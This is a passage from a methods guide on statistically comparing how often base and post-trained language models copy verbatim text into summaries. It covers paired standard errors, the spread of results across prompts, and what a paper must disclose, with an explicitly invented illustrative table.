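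Now suppose 10% of the base model's summaries contain a 20-word run from the article, against 16% of the final model's. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the difference, is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 455 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 455) = 0.022

The difference of 6 points is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If the team had treated all 1,000 summaries as independent, it would have reported 4.0 standard errors. Miller found larger distortions in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

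**Pairing by source.** The calculation so far treats the two models as if they had summarized different articles. In fact they summarized the same ones, and an article that tempts one model to copy will probably tempt the other. Subtracting one model's copy rate from the other's for each article removes the part that they share:

1. For each article, calculate the share of the base model's five summaries that copy, and the same for the final model.
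2. Subtract the first from the second.
3. Average the 200 differences.
4. Divide their standard deviation by √200 to get the standard error.

This method also accounts for the repeated samples, because each article contributes one number. If the two models' underlying copy rates have a correlation of 0.5 across articles, the standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.8, and the same 6-point difference becomes 3.3 standard errors.

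Pairing and repeated sampling work best together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 problems. The smallest difference that a simple comparison of two models can detect on it is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to about 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired comparisons with repeated samples.

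Based on the same figures, a study with 200 articles and five samples each has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 570 articles.

The team can conclude that the models copy equally only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within limits it set in advance, such as 5 points either way. Finding no clear difference is not enough to support that conclusion.

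The standard error also depends on what the team wants to generalize about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all similar questions. The paired calculation above is for the second, so its results apply only to articles like the ones in the sample. For example, a study of local news would provide little evidence about summaries of scientific papers.

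### Reporting the spread across prompts

The standard error describes how much the result could change with other articles and samples, but not with other prompts. Adding articles makes the standard error smaller without making the prompt more representative. A very large study with one prompt can therefore produce a precise result that another prompt would reverse.

Studies of other tasks suggest that prompts matter about this much. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and similar uses, with about 40 wordings for each of 11 tasks. Any of the six could rank first, depending on which wordings were chosen. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the answers were. Neither study measured copying.

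One simple way to report the spread is to give the difference between the models for every prompt, along with the lowest and highest differences. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does something similar for accuracy, using the gap between the best and worst of four prompts. It leaves out a fifth prompt because the format interfered with the scoring on one test. A study of copying may need similar exclusions, and should list them.

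The figures in this table are invented and describe summaries sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The copy rate is the share of summaries passing the filters that contain a 20-word run from the article. Accuracy and pass rates are percentages, with the base model's figure first.

| Prompt | Base copy rate | Final copy rate | Difference (standard error) | 95% interval | Accurate | Passed filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
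| Continuation | 10% | 16% | +6 (1.8) | +2.5 to +9.5 | 78 / 88 | 91 / 97 |
| Few-shot | 15% | 11% | −4 (1.8) | −7.5 to −0.5 | 87 / 89 | 96 / 98 |
| Transcript | 12% | 15% | +3 (1.9) | −0.7 to +6.7 | 74 / 88 | 80 / 98 |
| Chat template | 9% | 21% | +12 (2.1) | +7.9 to +16.1 | 70 / 90 | 52 / 99 |

A paper could take the first row and announce that post-training raises copying by 6 points. The number is right, but the second row contradicts the conclusion. A fair summary would be:

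The final model copied more often than the base model with a continuation prompt (16% against 10%), but less often with two worked examples (11% against 15%). Across four prompts the difference ranged from −4 to +12 points, so we cannot say whether post-training raises or lowers copying in general.

The other columns help to explain the reversal. With the chat template, the base model failed the filters almost half the time, so the 12-point difference is the least reliable. With the few-shot prompt, the models were about equally accurate, so this prompt gives the fairest comparison of how they paraphrase. But the base model's copy rate was also highest with this prompt, so it may have learned to copy from the examples. Rerunning the prompt with less extractive examples would test this.

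Averaging the four differences would give +4.25 points, but this figure would hide the disagreement among them and depend on which prompts the team happened to include. If the team registered the continuation prompt as its main comparison, that result still comes first in the paper, with the range in the same sentence or the next.

An overall copy rate can also hide differences between articles. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) calculates a success rate for each question across many wordings, then looks at how these rates vary. Calculating a copy rate for each article in the same way would show whether a prompt makes the model copy slightly more from every article or much more from a few.

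### What a paper must disclose

Another team should be able to repeat the study from the paper and its files. They should include:

- the exact name and version of every checkpoint and tokenizer, the numerical precision of the weights, and any instruction data known to be in the base model's training;
- the sources, their dates, the models' training cutoffs, and how the team selected the sources;
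- the full text of every prompt as the model received it, including examples, opening words and any system text that the template added;
- the prompts that the team tried and rejected, with the reasons;
- the temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, stop strings and token limit, and whether any penalty covered the prompt;
- the number of sources and of samples per source in each cell, and how many outputs reached the token limit;
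- the filters, the date the team froze them, the number of outputs each one removed from each cell, and the copy rates before and after filtering;
- the formula for each copy measure, its minimum match length, whether it counts words or tokens, and how it treats quotations and names;
- the training corpus searched, and whether it includes post-training data;
- output lengths and accuracy for every cell, who or what judged accuracy, and how often the judges agreed;
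- paired differences with their standard errors, and the range across prompts;
- the registered plan and every departure from it;
- the code and all outputs, or the positions and lengths of the matches if copyright prevents publishing the text.
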